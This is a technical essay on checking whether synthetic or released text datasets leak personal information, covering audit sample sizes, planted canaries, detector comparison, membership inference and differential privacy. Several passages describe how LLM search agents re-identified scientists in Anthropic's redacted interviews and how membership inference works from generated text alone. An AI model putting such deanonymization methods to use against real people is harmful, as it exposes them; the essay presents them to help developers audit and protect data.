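*Roleplaying with Structure* (Vu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes 14,630 therapy conversations written by seven open language models, 2,090 by each. One copy of each model played the therapist and another played the client. The conversations drew on the questionnaire answers and backgrounds of real people in a German psychiatric study. The team scanned the conversations with Presidio and "detected no instances of leakage".

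The scan is fair evidence that ordinary names are rare in the conversations. If there were ten, and Presidio had an independent 50% chance of catching each, it would miss all ten in about one scan in 1,000. But misses often aren't independent. If Presidio can't recognise lower-case names, the scan would find none of them, however many the dataset contained.

The result is less informative about leakage from the clients' records, because those contained no names. They listed details such as age, employment, number of children and the age at which depression began. Presidio doesn't check whether such details together identify one person.

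It is also unclear what the team scanned for. The therapist models were told to end each session by setting a date for the next one, and Presidio normally flags dates, as it did thousands of times in the maths tutoring sessions. A scan with default settings should therefore have produced many hits. The team probably turned off detection for some types of information or treated the hits as harmless, but doesn't say which in the appendix. Nor does it report the Presidio version, the detection threshold or any manual check.

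A long list of hits would have been no better as evidence of how much the filter missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two hypothetical datasets. The filter flags the same samples in both, and reviewers reach the same verdicts on them, but every sample that passed is clean in one dataset and bad in the other. The developer sees the same evidence in both cases, so it can't rule out the second. To estimate the misses, it has to read some of the samples that passed or make an assumption about how the filter fails.

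### Reading a random sample

Suppose a developer reads 300 randomly chosen samples that passed and finds none bad. If 1% of all passed samples were bad, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, estimates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of samples read.

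| Samples read, none bad | 95% upper bound | Bad samples that could remain per million |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 598 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100 |

The audit in the last row would take about 500 hours at a minute per sample. If the developer finds one bad sample among 300 instead of none, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

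Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that to rule out 1,000 bad samples in a million, a reviewer has to read about 3,000 chosen at random and find no bad ones. Without assumptions about where the bad samples are, even the best possible method would require reading about 900 on average to pass a clean dataset 95% of the time.

In the therapy study, two psychotherapists read 35 randomly chosen conversations, five from each model, to grade the therapist's skill. If they had also looked for personal details and found none, the upper bound would have been roughly 8%, or 1,200 conversations.

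*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines "elusion", a term lawyers use when searching large document collections, as the share of relevant items among those left unreviewed. Elusion equals a dataset's residual rate if the developer discards every flagged sample. If the developer masks or rewrites flagged samples instead, the audit should include those too.

To estimate recall, the developer also needs to know how many bad samples the filter caught. In the invented dataset from the start, the filter flagged 160 bad samples and passed 9,750 samples, 40 of them bad. An audit of 300 passed samples would find none of the 40 about 29% of the time. In that case, the developer could say that the filter missed at most about 97 bad samples, so its recall is at least 160 / (160 + 97) = 62%, compared with a true recall of 80%.

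If the audit finds one bad sample, the estimated recall is 160 / 192.5, or 83%. The developer read all the flagged samples but only one in 32.5 of the others, so the one found in the audit represents an estimated 32.5 misses. Calculating recall as 160 / 161, or 99%, would ignore this difference in sampling rates.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) handles this distinction well. It tests a scanner that looks for security faults in software connecting AI models to other tools. One person checked 294 of the scanner's findings and 120 files in which it had found nothing. Recall within this mostly flagged sample was 94% to 100%, depending on the fault, but the paper doesn't present this as the scanner's overall recall. It separately reports that two of the 120 unflagged files (1.7%, 95% interval 0.5% to 5.9%) had a real fault.

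An audit can also lose its value if the developer uses it to improve the filter. If the 300 samples include a missed phone number, the developer may add a pattern that catches it, run the filter again and find no misses in the same 300. That result is weak evidence about the other samples, because the developer wrote the new pattern to fit these 300. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a fresh sample after any such change.

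### Reading more of the near misses

If toxic samples that passed tend to have scores just below the threshold, the developer can find more of them by reading more samples from that range. Suppose a filter with a threshold of 0.5 passes 100,000 samples, and the developer reads 500 from each of two groups:

| Toxicity score | Samples | Actually toxic | Read | Average number of toxic samples found | Samples each find stands for |
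|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 5,000 | 200 | 500 | 20 | 10 |
| Below 0.3 | 95,000 | 10 | 500 | 0.05 | 190 |

A simple random sample of 1,000 examples would contain about two toxic ones, and the developer would have to read more than 5,000 to estimate the total as precisely as this method does.

The developer then has to weight the results. Twenty toxic samples found in the upper group represent 200 toxic samples in the dataset, or 0.2% of it. Without weights, finding 20 toxic samples among the 1,000 read would suggest a rate of 2%, which is ten times too high.

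*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without fixed groups. Pinterest uses it every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. The chance of choosing an item rises with its risk score and its number of views. Each bad item counts in inverse proportion to that chance, so an item a tenth as likely to be chosen gets ten times the weight. A small constant added to the score gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of being chosen.

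This precaution matters because the method saves labour only if the scores are informative. In the example, even if none of the 500 low-scoring samples read is toxic, the full group of 95,000 could still contain about 570 toxic ones. Polite arguments against a group often score low, so a developer worried about them should read more low-scoring samples, even though this reduces the labour saved. The weighted sample is also less useful for unrelated questions, such as how many samples mention a town. By the formula that Dobi and colleagues use, these 1,000 readings would give an estimate only about as precise as 550 random ones.

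### When the reader makes mistakes

These calculations assume that the people reading the samples make no mistakes. In the redaction study by Brynjólfsson and colleagues, people caught about 89% of mandatory items, such as passwords. If readers catch bad samples at that rate, finding none in 300 gives an upper bound of 1.1% instead of 1%. People caught 48% of contextual items, and at that rate the bound would be about 2.1%. Both bounds are probably too low, since items that a detector missed may also be harder for people to notice.

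When bad samples are rare, false alarms can distort an estimate even more than misses. Suppose 0.1% of passed samples are bad, and a reader catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. The reader will report a rate of about 0.19%, nearly twice the true one. If the developer knows the reader's recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, recovers the true rate:

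```
true rate = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)
```

A second person can quickly catch most false alarms by rechecking the few samples the reader flagged. Misses are harder to correct because they are among the hundreds of samples the reader called clean. The developer can have another person independently read some of those, or mix a few known bad samples into the reader's set to see whether the reader notices them.

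Readers should also not know what the filter decided, because they may look less carefully at a sample that passed. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) took this precaution in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, an audit of Slovak web text. They mixed 40 random documents with 318 from groups that an AI model had flagged as possibly faulty, and hid the origin of each from the native speaker who labelled them. Only 25 of the random documents received a label, and two of those (8%) were faulty. With so few documents, the true rate could be as high as 25%.

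A language model can read far more samples than a person can. Dobi and colleagues report that using one cut Pinterest's labelling costs by a factor of more than ten. They first compare the model's labels with the majority label from three people. A dataset developer needs a similar comparison, especially if the filter or the generator uses the same model, because that model may miss the same problems again.

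### Planting known items

A developer can measure recall without reading many samples by inserting known items before running the filter. For example, if the developer adds 200 invented phone numbers to the text and the filter catches 180, its recall on them is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. The developer keeps a list of the altered samples to remove them before release. Researchers plant similar items, called "canaries", in training data to test what a model has memorised.

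Planted items may be easier to catch than natural ones, because developers tend to plant the formats they already know about. Suppose 70% of the phone numbers in a dataset have an ordinary format, which the filter catches 98% of the time, and the rest are spelled out or split up, which it catches 20% of the time. Of 1,000 real numbers, it would catch 746. A developer who had planted only ordinary numbers would estimate the filter's recall at 98% and conclude from the 746 caught that it had missed about 15, when it had missed 254.

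*Point-in-Time Audit Before Alpha* (2026) shows how a perfect score on a small test leaves recall uncertain. Its checker looks for rule violations in tests of trading strategies, and it caught all 40 that the researchers planted. With only 40 violations, the 95% confidence interval for recall extends down to 91%. For any one kind of violation, it extends down to 68%, because the researchers planted only eight of each. The planted violations also matched rules built into the checker, so the researchers make no claim about other kinds.

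To make the test harder, a developer can ask someone who hasn't seen the filter's rules to write the planted items, and can include typos, spelled-out digits and several languages. A planted item can also be too hard. For instance, a filter may miss part of a safe address ending in ".example" because the ending is too long for its email pattern, although few natural addresses have such a long ending.

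In some datasets, the items a filter should catch are already known. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) uses customer service dialogues in which annotators had labelled values such as names and account details, and counts how many survive anonymisation. Generated data often comes with a similar list, because a script or prompt supplied the names, but the list doesn't include anything the model added by itself.

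Searching only for exact copies of planted items can make a filter look better than it is. *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (2026) tests a system that answers questions in five languages from documents with planted personal details. The paper counts only word-for-word leaks and notes that this may miss details the model paraphrased or wrote in another alphabet.

*MCPHunt* (2026) gives an idea of how large this gap can be. It plants secret values in the data that AI agents handle, then searches for exact copies in what the agents send out. In 698 runs, an agent read sensitive data but the search found nothing. A language model examined 150 of these runs and found a secret, part of one or a recognisable description in 12 (8%). At that rate, the search would have missed about 56 of the 698.

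### Borrowing recall from a benchmark

Using a detector's published recall avoids this work, but the figure may not hold for a new dataset, partly because datasets contain different mixtures of items. A detector that catches 95% of email addresses and 60% of names has a recall of 78% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. With the same detection rates, its recall falls to 64% in dialogues with nine names for every email address.

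Recall for a single type can also vary widely between tools. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) checks four detectors against hand labels on 1,773 scanned documents. Presidio found 97% of the documents with a US social security number, Google's detector 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's cloud service 70%. The hand labels cover eleven sensitive types, seven of which none of the detectors supports. Presidio's 97% is consistent with its poor results on the sensitive items in *REDACT*, because those items include religion and health.

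The recall a tool can achieve is also easy to confuse with the recall it did achieve. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) examines search queries anonymised for release under the EU's Digital Markets Act. It calculates that if each query contained one identifier, the detector would need a recall of at least 88% to keep the privacy risk acceptable. It considers this achievable with current tools, but the recall of the tool actually used is unknown. The required recall also rises with the number of identifiers, to about 94% if a query contained two and the misses were independent.

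### Comparing two detectors

A second detector can help estimate what the first one missed. Suppose that, after people remove the false positives, one detector has found 80 names and another has found 60, with 48 in common. The first detector caught 48 of the second one's 60 names, or 80%. If it catches 80% of all names, its 80 finds imply a total of 100:

```
estimated total = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100
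```

Together the detectors found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different names out of an estimated 80 × 60 / 48 = 100, so about eight got past both. Biologists developed this method, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, to count fish and waterfowl. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) applies it to searches by several people and identifies its key assumption, that every item is equally easy to find.

Detectors usually violate this assumption because the same items are easy for them to detect. Suppose the dataset also contains 50 lower-case names that neither detector can recognise. The counts are still 80, 60 and 48, and the estimate is still eight misses, but the true number is 58.

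This happened with an early estimate of the size of the web. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes how two researchers in 1998 compared the pages indexed by six search engines. They recognised that the engines tended to find the same pages and called their figure a lower bound. A 2004 reanalysis, which allowed for some pages being easier to find than others, gave an estimate about 2.5 times as high.

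*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) rejects using the method to count wrongful removals by social media moderators. Auditors are more likely to catch obvious mistakes, and users are more likely to appeal them, so the overlap between audits and appeals is misleadingly large.

The formula overestimates the total when detectors specialise in different types of identifier. If a regex finds 80 phone numbers and an NER model finds 60 names, with only two items in common, the formula gives a total of 2,400. Developers should therefore estimate the total for each type of identifier separately.

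The disagreements between detectors can be more useful than the estimated total. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (Adegbenro, 2026) used keywords and a separate classifier to look for bets about Africa and Latin America in 2,000 listings from a prediction market. The keywords found 49 and the classifier found 56, with 30 in common, which implies about 91 in all, 16 of them missed by both. Adegbenro doesn't rely on this estimate, because the two methods tend to find the same listings. But one of the 26 listings that only the classifier found showed that the keyword search skipped listings that named a country only through its leader, such as Venezuela's Maduro. An earlier check had revealed the same fault.

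That fault also shows that counting misses doesn't measure how much each one matters. In a second audit, weighted toward listings with more money traded on them, the system captured only 63% of the relevant value because it missed a few large groups of bets. Similarly, a dataset filter could catch 99% of personal details but miss the only working database password.

### What a dataset card should report

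A dataset card is the description that a publisher releases with a dataset. Readers can judge the screening only if the card says what the developers ran and how they checked it. For an invented dataset of a million samples, the entries might be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tools and versions | Presidio 2.2 with spaCy's large English model, version 3.8; Detoxify 0.5, "unbiased" model |
| Types and patterns | Names, emails, phone numbers and payment cards; dates switched off; custom patterns published with the code |
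| Thresholds | Presidio 0.4; Detoxify 0.5 |
| Samples removed | 11,200 for personal information and 3,100 for toxicity, with a count for each type |
| Languages | 96% English and 4% Spanish; no Spanish model used |
| Audit | Two people read 1,000 random samples from the final version and found two with a private person's name; 95% upper bound 0.63% |

The language entry in this example shows a weakness, since 40,000 Spanish samples went through a detector built for English. A later user, such as SK Telecom, can use the audit entry to decide whether to scan the data again. If the developers also compared two detectors, readers can repeat the estimate from just the number of confirmed items each detector found and the number both found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) makes the same point about factory inspectors.

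The audit is the main extra work, because most of the other entries are settings the software already needs to run. Lexsi Labs' example configuration for CuratorKIT names the Detoxify model and both thresholds, so a developer could publish that file with the dataset.

Published descriptions vary widely. Vu and colleagues name their tool and result but give none of the other entries for the scan. Liu and colleagues state that they have no recall figure for *CompanionBench*, which is more informative than an unexplained claim that a dataset is clean.

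*An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026) gives much fuller counts, though for writing faults rather than personal information. It presents 10,985 generated conversations between text-message scammers and their victims. The paper names the script that scanned them, lists the five faults it looks for and breaks down the flagged conversations by type of scam. The script flagged 46.5% of the fake kidnapping conversations and less than 6% of every other type, a difference that an overall rate alone would hide. Readers can also use the breakdown to check the overall rate, which the text gives as 14.5%. The flagged conversations in the breakdown add up to 993, or 9.0%. The higher figure may count some conversations more than once.

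## Personal information that remains when no identifier is left

A dataset can pass every filter and still reveal something about a real person. PII detectors mostly look for items such as names and phone numbers. Even if a detector found all of these, the remaining details in a sample may fit only one person. The dataset as a whole may also carry statistical signs of the private records its generator learned from, even if no single sample identifies anyone.

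### How three details identify one person

Suppose a developer uses real messages to a counselling service as seed documents. One comes from a primary school teacher who survived a lightning strike last summer and has been drinking heavily since. The generated version changes her name and wording but keeps her job, her town and the lightning. With invented figures for a country of 50 million, the details narrow the population like this:

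| What a reader knows | People who fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50,000,000 |
| Primary school teacher | 300,000 |
| Primary school teacher in a town of 30,000 | 180 |
| The same, and survived a lightning strike last summer | 1 |

All three details are quasi-identifiers, and none would identify her without the others. Neighbours who remember the lightning strike would also learn about the drinking. A stranger could find her through the local newspaper.

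Making details vaguer helps only if the developer picks the right ones. If lightning strikes one person in a million each year, masking the town would leave a roughly 74% chance that no other teacher in the country fits the description. Removing the lightning strike and keeping the town would leave 180 candidates. A PII detector is more likely to mask the town, because many detectors have a category for places, but none of those described earlier has one for unusual events.

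Ordinary details can also be enough to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites older research which found that postcode, birth date and gender together pick out 87% of people in the US. In another study, knowing where a person was at four different times was enough to pick out 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records. Those studies used structured data, which a simple program can match. Free text was safer mainly because someone had to read it and search for each person by hand, and language models can now do both.

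### Anthropic's interviews with scientists

In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they use AI. Anthropic had redacted some details, but the interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output, and few projects are exactly alike.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used one language model to pick out 24 interviews that discussed published work. Another model searched the web for publications that matched the work described in each interview. Li checked the seven highest-confidence matches and accepted six. A matching paper doesn't always identify the interviewee, because most papers have several authors, but some of the matches were theses, which have only one. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about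 four minutes.

Lermen and colleagues then ran their own search agent on 33 of the interviews. It named 11 people, and the team rejected two of them because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. That leaves nine, about 7% of the 125 scientists. The agent refused or gave no name for the other 22. The team judged the matches by hand and says it can't fully verify them.

The same researchers also tested the agent where they knew the right answers. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers from what the agent saw. It named 226 (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly. People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, so the rate for careful users is probably much lower. Some text is also harder to trace, and the team cites a study in which even the best language models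 struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

Being identified could hurt the scientists. According to Li, some of them criticised colleagues, doubted their own technical skills or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. The risk also grows over time. The seventh match, which Li rejected, seemed to concern a paper still under review, and the speaker would be easier to find once that paper was published.

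Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the script for another group of participants included a promise that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Consent can justify publishing text that identifies someone, but it doesn't make the text anonymous, and a later user who sees the redactions may assume it is.

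The interviews were with real people, so the finding applies to generated text only where that text is built on real records. An agent that searches for one of the invented people in *Privasis* should find nobody, apart from chance resemblances. But most of the examples in *CompanionBench*, and the therapy dialogues by Vu and colleagues, are based on real people. The vaguer details in *CompanionBench* make a search harder, but nobody can tell from the replacement rules alone whether it is hard enough to prevent identification.

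Developers of such datasets can find out more by trying the attack themselves, which Lermen and colleagues suggest doing before any irreversible release. Their agent cost $1 to $4 per person, so testing 1,000 samples would cost at most about $4,000. Developers who still have the seed documents can also check the agent's answers, which an outsider usually can't. A failed search is only weak reassurance, because next year's agents will search better and more information will be online.

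### What survives masking and rewriting

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah et al., 2025) measures how much information remains in a text after different kinds of cleaning. It uses patient descriptions from US medical licensing exams and real conversations with ChatGPT. A simulated attacker knows three facts about a person, worded differently from the original, and looks for the cleaned record that best matches them. A language model then estimates how much of the original record the attacker can learn from that match.

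| | Patient information left | Chat information left | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 85% | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's PII tool | 74% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4o removes personal details, then paraphrases | 67% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4o guesses personal traits and removes the clues, three times | 47% | 54% | 62% |
| New text from a model trained on the originals | 48% | 17% | 61% |

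The last column shows how well another model answered the exam questions using the cleaned patient descriptions, which is a rough test of whether the descriptions were still useful.

The 74% for Microsoft's tool measures how much the attacker could still learn, not the share of patients identified. Much of what remains is medical detail, which is the reason for having the dataset. The 74% is better compared with the score for the unchanged text, which was 85% rather than 100%, partly because the attacker sometimes picked the wrong record. By that comparison, the tool removed only about an eighth of what the attacker could learn.

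How well the tool protects someone also depends on what the attacker knows. With three facts from the start of a patient description, usually including age, sex and main complaint, the attacker picked the right record 62% of the time after the tool had run, compared with 91% for unchanged text. With three facts from the end, such as laboratory results, the rates were 82% and 90%. The tool therefore helped most against an attacker who knew what a neighbour might know, and least against one who had seen part of the medical file.

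Counting shared words is a poor way to check for this kind of leak. Xin and colleagues scored privacy by how little the wording of the matched record overlapped with the original. Patient descriptions processed with Microsoft's tool scored 0.73 out of 1, but the unchanged descriptions scored 0.71. A developer who checks only that generated samples share few phrases with their seeds would miss a paraphrase that keeps every fact.

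*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no list of items to remove can guarantee privacy, because whether a detail is private depends on its context. For example, mentioning a lightning strike is harmless in most texts, but it identifies the teacher in hers. According to the paper, removing listed items still reduces the risk, but by an unknown amount.

### Membership inference from generated text alone

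For the last row of the table, the developer trains a model on all the private records and uses it to generate new ones, instead of rewriting the records one at a time. No generated text has to correspond to any one record, but membership inference may still show that a particular record was in the training data.

The fact that a record was in a model's training data can itself be sensitive. If a model was trained on letters from an epilepsy clinic, finding that someone's letter was among them shows that the person was a patient there. Someone who already has the letter would know that, so researchers mostly use this attack, called membership inference, to measure leakage. If it fails, harder attacks, such as reconstructing an unknown letter, should fail too.

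In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested how well the attack works when the attacker has only the generated text. They trained Mistral 7B on excerpts from film reviews, and separately on news articles. They also wrote 1,000 test passages, or canaries, most of them 50 words long, and put about half into the training data, 12 times each. The model then generated a new dataset as large as the original, and they used the attack to try to identify which canaries had been in the training data.

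The best method uses an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it. Here it looks at only one previous word:

1. The attacker counts how often each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, occurs in the generated data.
2. For each word in a canary, the attacker estimates how likely it is to follow the word before it:

```
P(word | previous word) = (count of the pair + 1) / (count of the previous word + V)
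```

3. The attacker multiplies these probabilities to get one figure for the whole canary.
4. The attacker divides that figure by its average over datasets from four other models, two of which learned from the canary and two of which didn't. A high result suggests that the canary was in the training data.

*V* is the number of different words in the vocabulary, and adding 1 prevents a pair that never occurs from making the whole product zero. Suppose a canary contains the words "copper umbrella", the vocabulary has 20,000 words, and "copper" occurs 100 times in the generated data. If "copper umbrella" never occurs, its probability is 1 / 20,100. If it occurs twice, the probability is three times as high. One such pair could easily occur by chance, but the product combines all 49 pairs in a 50-word canary.

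Meeus and colleagues report the result as an AUC, which is the chance that a canary from the training data scores higher than one that was left out. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The paper's summary reports an AUC of up to 0.71 for film reviews and 0.66 for news. Its detailed results include higher figures of 0.74 and 0.68 for canaries taken from real reviews and articles. An attacker with access to the model's own probabilities achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.999.

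Repetition narrows this gap. The attack on the generated film reviews did about as well with canaries repeated 16 times as the attack on the model did with canaries repeated twice. When the researchers allowed few false positives, 16 repetitions in the attack on the reviews were equivalent to only about one in the attack on the model. Releasing the text therefore still exposes some information, but much less than releasing the model.

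A filter that searches for copied text would not find these traces. In one version of the film review test, an average of 4.9 four-word sequences from each canary appeared in the generated data when the model had been trained on that canary, compared with 4.1 when it hadn't. Eight-word sequences almost never appeared. The traces are small changes in how often ordinary word pairs appear, so developers can't remove them by deleting a few samples.

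An AUC of 0.71 is still too low to tell reliably whether any one person was in the data. In tests with 16 repetitions, the attack identified between 4% and 10% of the included canaries while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. At the 10% rate, an attacker who tested 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the data, would correctly identify 10 and wrongly flag 99. Most personal records also occur only once, although someone who writes to the same service every week may repeat the same story many times.

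The team also found that the strangest canaries were hard to detect in generated text. The model memorised random-looking passages well but seldom reproduced anything like them when asked for a film review. For both datasets, the most detectable canaries started like ordinary texts and then became unusual. This suggests that real records that follow the same pattern are the most exposed. The teacher's message might be one of them, since it could start like many other requests for help.

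### Training a model on the released data

Counting word pairs misses subtler patterns. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, June 2026) describes a stronger test. The test is to train a second model on the generated dataset and check whether it has learned canaries that were given only to the first model.

The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails together with 3,000 canaries, and kept another 3,000 out. That model wrote 100,000 new emails, and a fresh copy of Gemma learned from those. For each canary, the researchers compared the probability that the fresh copy gave it before and after this training:

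```
score = log P(canary, after training) − log P(canary, before training)
```

If canaries that the first model was trained on gain more than those it wasn't, information about them must have passed through the generated emails. The test was much better than word-pair counts at telling the two groups apart. Although the second model was never trained on the canaries themselves, it could also complete some of them. Given a canary's first 50 tokens, it produced the next 10 correctly or nearly correctly more often when the first model had seen that canary.

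The conditions made leaks easier to find. In the main results, each canary appeared ten times, and the canaries together replaced 6.4% of the training emails. The team also ran the word-pair method on a single dataset, without the comparison datasets that Meeus and colleagues used, which probably explains some of the gap between the two tests. Like Meeus and colleagues, the team found that the generated emails leaked considerably less than the model that wrote them.

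Developers have to plan this audit early, because the canaries must be in the private data before the generator learns from it. They also have to train a second model, but they can test the exact dataset they intend to publish. Any leak the audit finds is real, but a better attack might still succeed when the audit finds none. Mitchell and colleagues call a clean result a "necessary but often insufficient condition" for privacy.

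### What differential privacy guarantees

An audit shows that at least a certain amount of personal information leaks, whereas differential privacy limits how much can leak, even through attacks nobody has invented yet. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains how to generate data under such a limit.

Imagine running the whole generation process twice, once with the teacher's message in the private data and once without it. The process involves chance, so each run could produce many different datasets. Differential privacy requires every possible outcome to be almost as likely in one case as in the other:

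```
P(outcome with the message) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ
```

The same must hold with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. The term δ (delta) allows for rare exceptions, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

The limit on the ratio is also a limit on what an attacker can conclude. The next table shows how sure an attacker could become that the teacher's message was in the data, leaving out δ:

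| ε | Largest ratio | If 1% sure beforehand | If 50% sure beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 17% | 95% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | Over 99.99% |

Ponomareva and colleagues describe ε values below 1 as strong and values below 10 as reasonable. The table shows that an ε near 10 guarantees very little by itself. But its figures assume the worst case, in which the attacker may know every other record in the dataset, and real attackers usually know far less. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend audits as well, especially when ε is large.

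Unlike a PII filter, differential privacy doesn't depend on recognising what is private. It limits the influence of the lightning strike as much as that of the teacher's name. The limit holds whatever anyone later does with the output, so a developer can generate a million samples from a model trained this way, and others can train new models on them, without weakening the guarantee.

The usual method changes how the generator is trained. Ordinary training adjusts the model slightly after each batch of data. The private version calculates separately how each record in the batch would change the model, caps the size of each change, and adds random noise to the total. If the cap is 1, a change of 0.5 is kept in full, while a change of 8 from an unusual record is cut to 1. The noise then hides much of each record's remaining influence.

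### What the guarantee costs

The cap and the noise also blur rare details that a dataset may need. Xin and colleagues tested this with the exam patients:

| | Patient information left | Exam questions answered correctly | Coherence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 85% | 69% | 3.79 |
| Generated without differential privacy | 48% | 61% | 3.48 |
| Generated with ε = 1,024 | 10% | 42% | 2.23 |
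| Generated with ε = 3 | 8% | 41% | 2.04 |
| No patient description | | 44% | |

The model answered more questions correctly with no description than with the private descriptions. One of these, generated with ε = 3, describes a physical examination that found no abnormalities but later mentions a mass in the abdomen.

In the row for ε = 1,024, the guarantee offers no meaningful protection, because the permitted ratio, *e* to the power of 1,024, has 445 digits. The fall from 48% to 10% must therefore come from the practical effects of the cap and the noise, and perhaps partly from the poor quality of the text, since an attacker also learns less from a muddled description.

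Xin and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so their results probably overstate the drawbacks for a current generator. Ponomareva and colleagues report that training a large language model with differential privacy gives the best private text if the developer has enough data and computing power. Calculating and capping each record's effect separately makes training much slower. The noise the method adds also has to be small compared with the patterns the records share, so it typically needs tens of thousands of records or people, and a clinic with 2,000 patients probably has too few.

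### A secret in many records

The guarantee applies to one unit of data, and the developer decides what that unit is. If the unit is a single message and the teacher wrote 20 messages about the lightning, the model can learn about the lightning from all of them. For a group of records, ε is multiplied by the size of the group, and δ also grows. With ε = 1 for each message, the largest ratio is 2.7 for one message, 148 for five and about 485 million for 20.

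The developer can solve this by treating everything one person wrote as a single unit. Ponomareva and colleagues generally recommend this, although it needs reliable records of who wrote what. If someone has two accounts, for example, an intended ε of 1 becomes 2 for that person, which means weaker protection.

Differential privacy doesn't fully protect a secret that several people share. If five relatives each write to the service about one family member's illness, that secret gets only the weaker protection of an ε five times as large. The person who is ill may not have written anything. Emails and chats often contain such secrets, because each message involves at least two people and may mention others.

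Differential privacy also leaves patterns across the whole dataset unprotected on purpose, because the generated data is meant to preserve them. If most of a clinic's patients report the same side effect, the generated letters should show that. Differential privacy covers only the private records used in the protected step. A phone number that the base model had already memorised from the web can still appear in the output, so the output still needs a PII filter. The protection doesn't apply if a developer gives a model a real record and asks for a different version, however different the result looks.

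### When data counts as anonymous in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, so publishers have a strong incentive to call their datasets anonymous. Data is anonymous only if neither the publisher nor anyone else could identify a person by any means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology, so removing direct identifiers isn't enough. Li's attack cost less than $0.50 and took four minutes, which makes it hard to call such an attack unlikely.

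Whether data counts as personal can depend on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that such data can be personal for an organisation that can match the codes to names without being personal for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone.

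The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, takes a similar approach in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026.

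The law may also change. The European Commission proposed rewriting the definition of personal data in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The EU's member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. They will negotiate with the European Parliament from that position, and the existing test applies until the institutions agree on a change.

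An approach that depends on the recipient is little help with a dataset that anyone can download. The recipients include the teacher's neighbours, her employer and anyone with a search agent, so the publisher must consider what any of them could find out. A publisher who gets this wrong can face a penalty. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over data that was supposed to be anonymous but was not.

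Differential privacy can support a claim that data is anonymous but doesn't prove it. Ponomareva and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, write that data generated with suitable settings and audits can be treated as fully anonymous. But the GDPR doesn't specify a sufficient value of ε, and a regulator could reasonably ask about secrets that appear in several people's records.

### What gated access adds

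A publisher can also limit who gets the data. With gated access, users must identify themselves and accept conditions before downloading a dataset, usually including a ban on trying to identify anyone in it. This can matter legally as well as practically, because a smaller group of known recipients has fewer means of identifying people.

A dispute over Google's search data shows how far regulators may accept this argument. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Google's parent company Alphabet must share search and click data with rival search engines. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for click data it called highly unique. As the title suggests, a lawyer thinks this conflicts with the board's own guidance.

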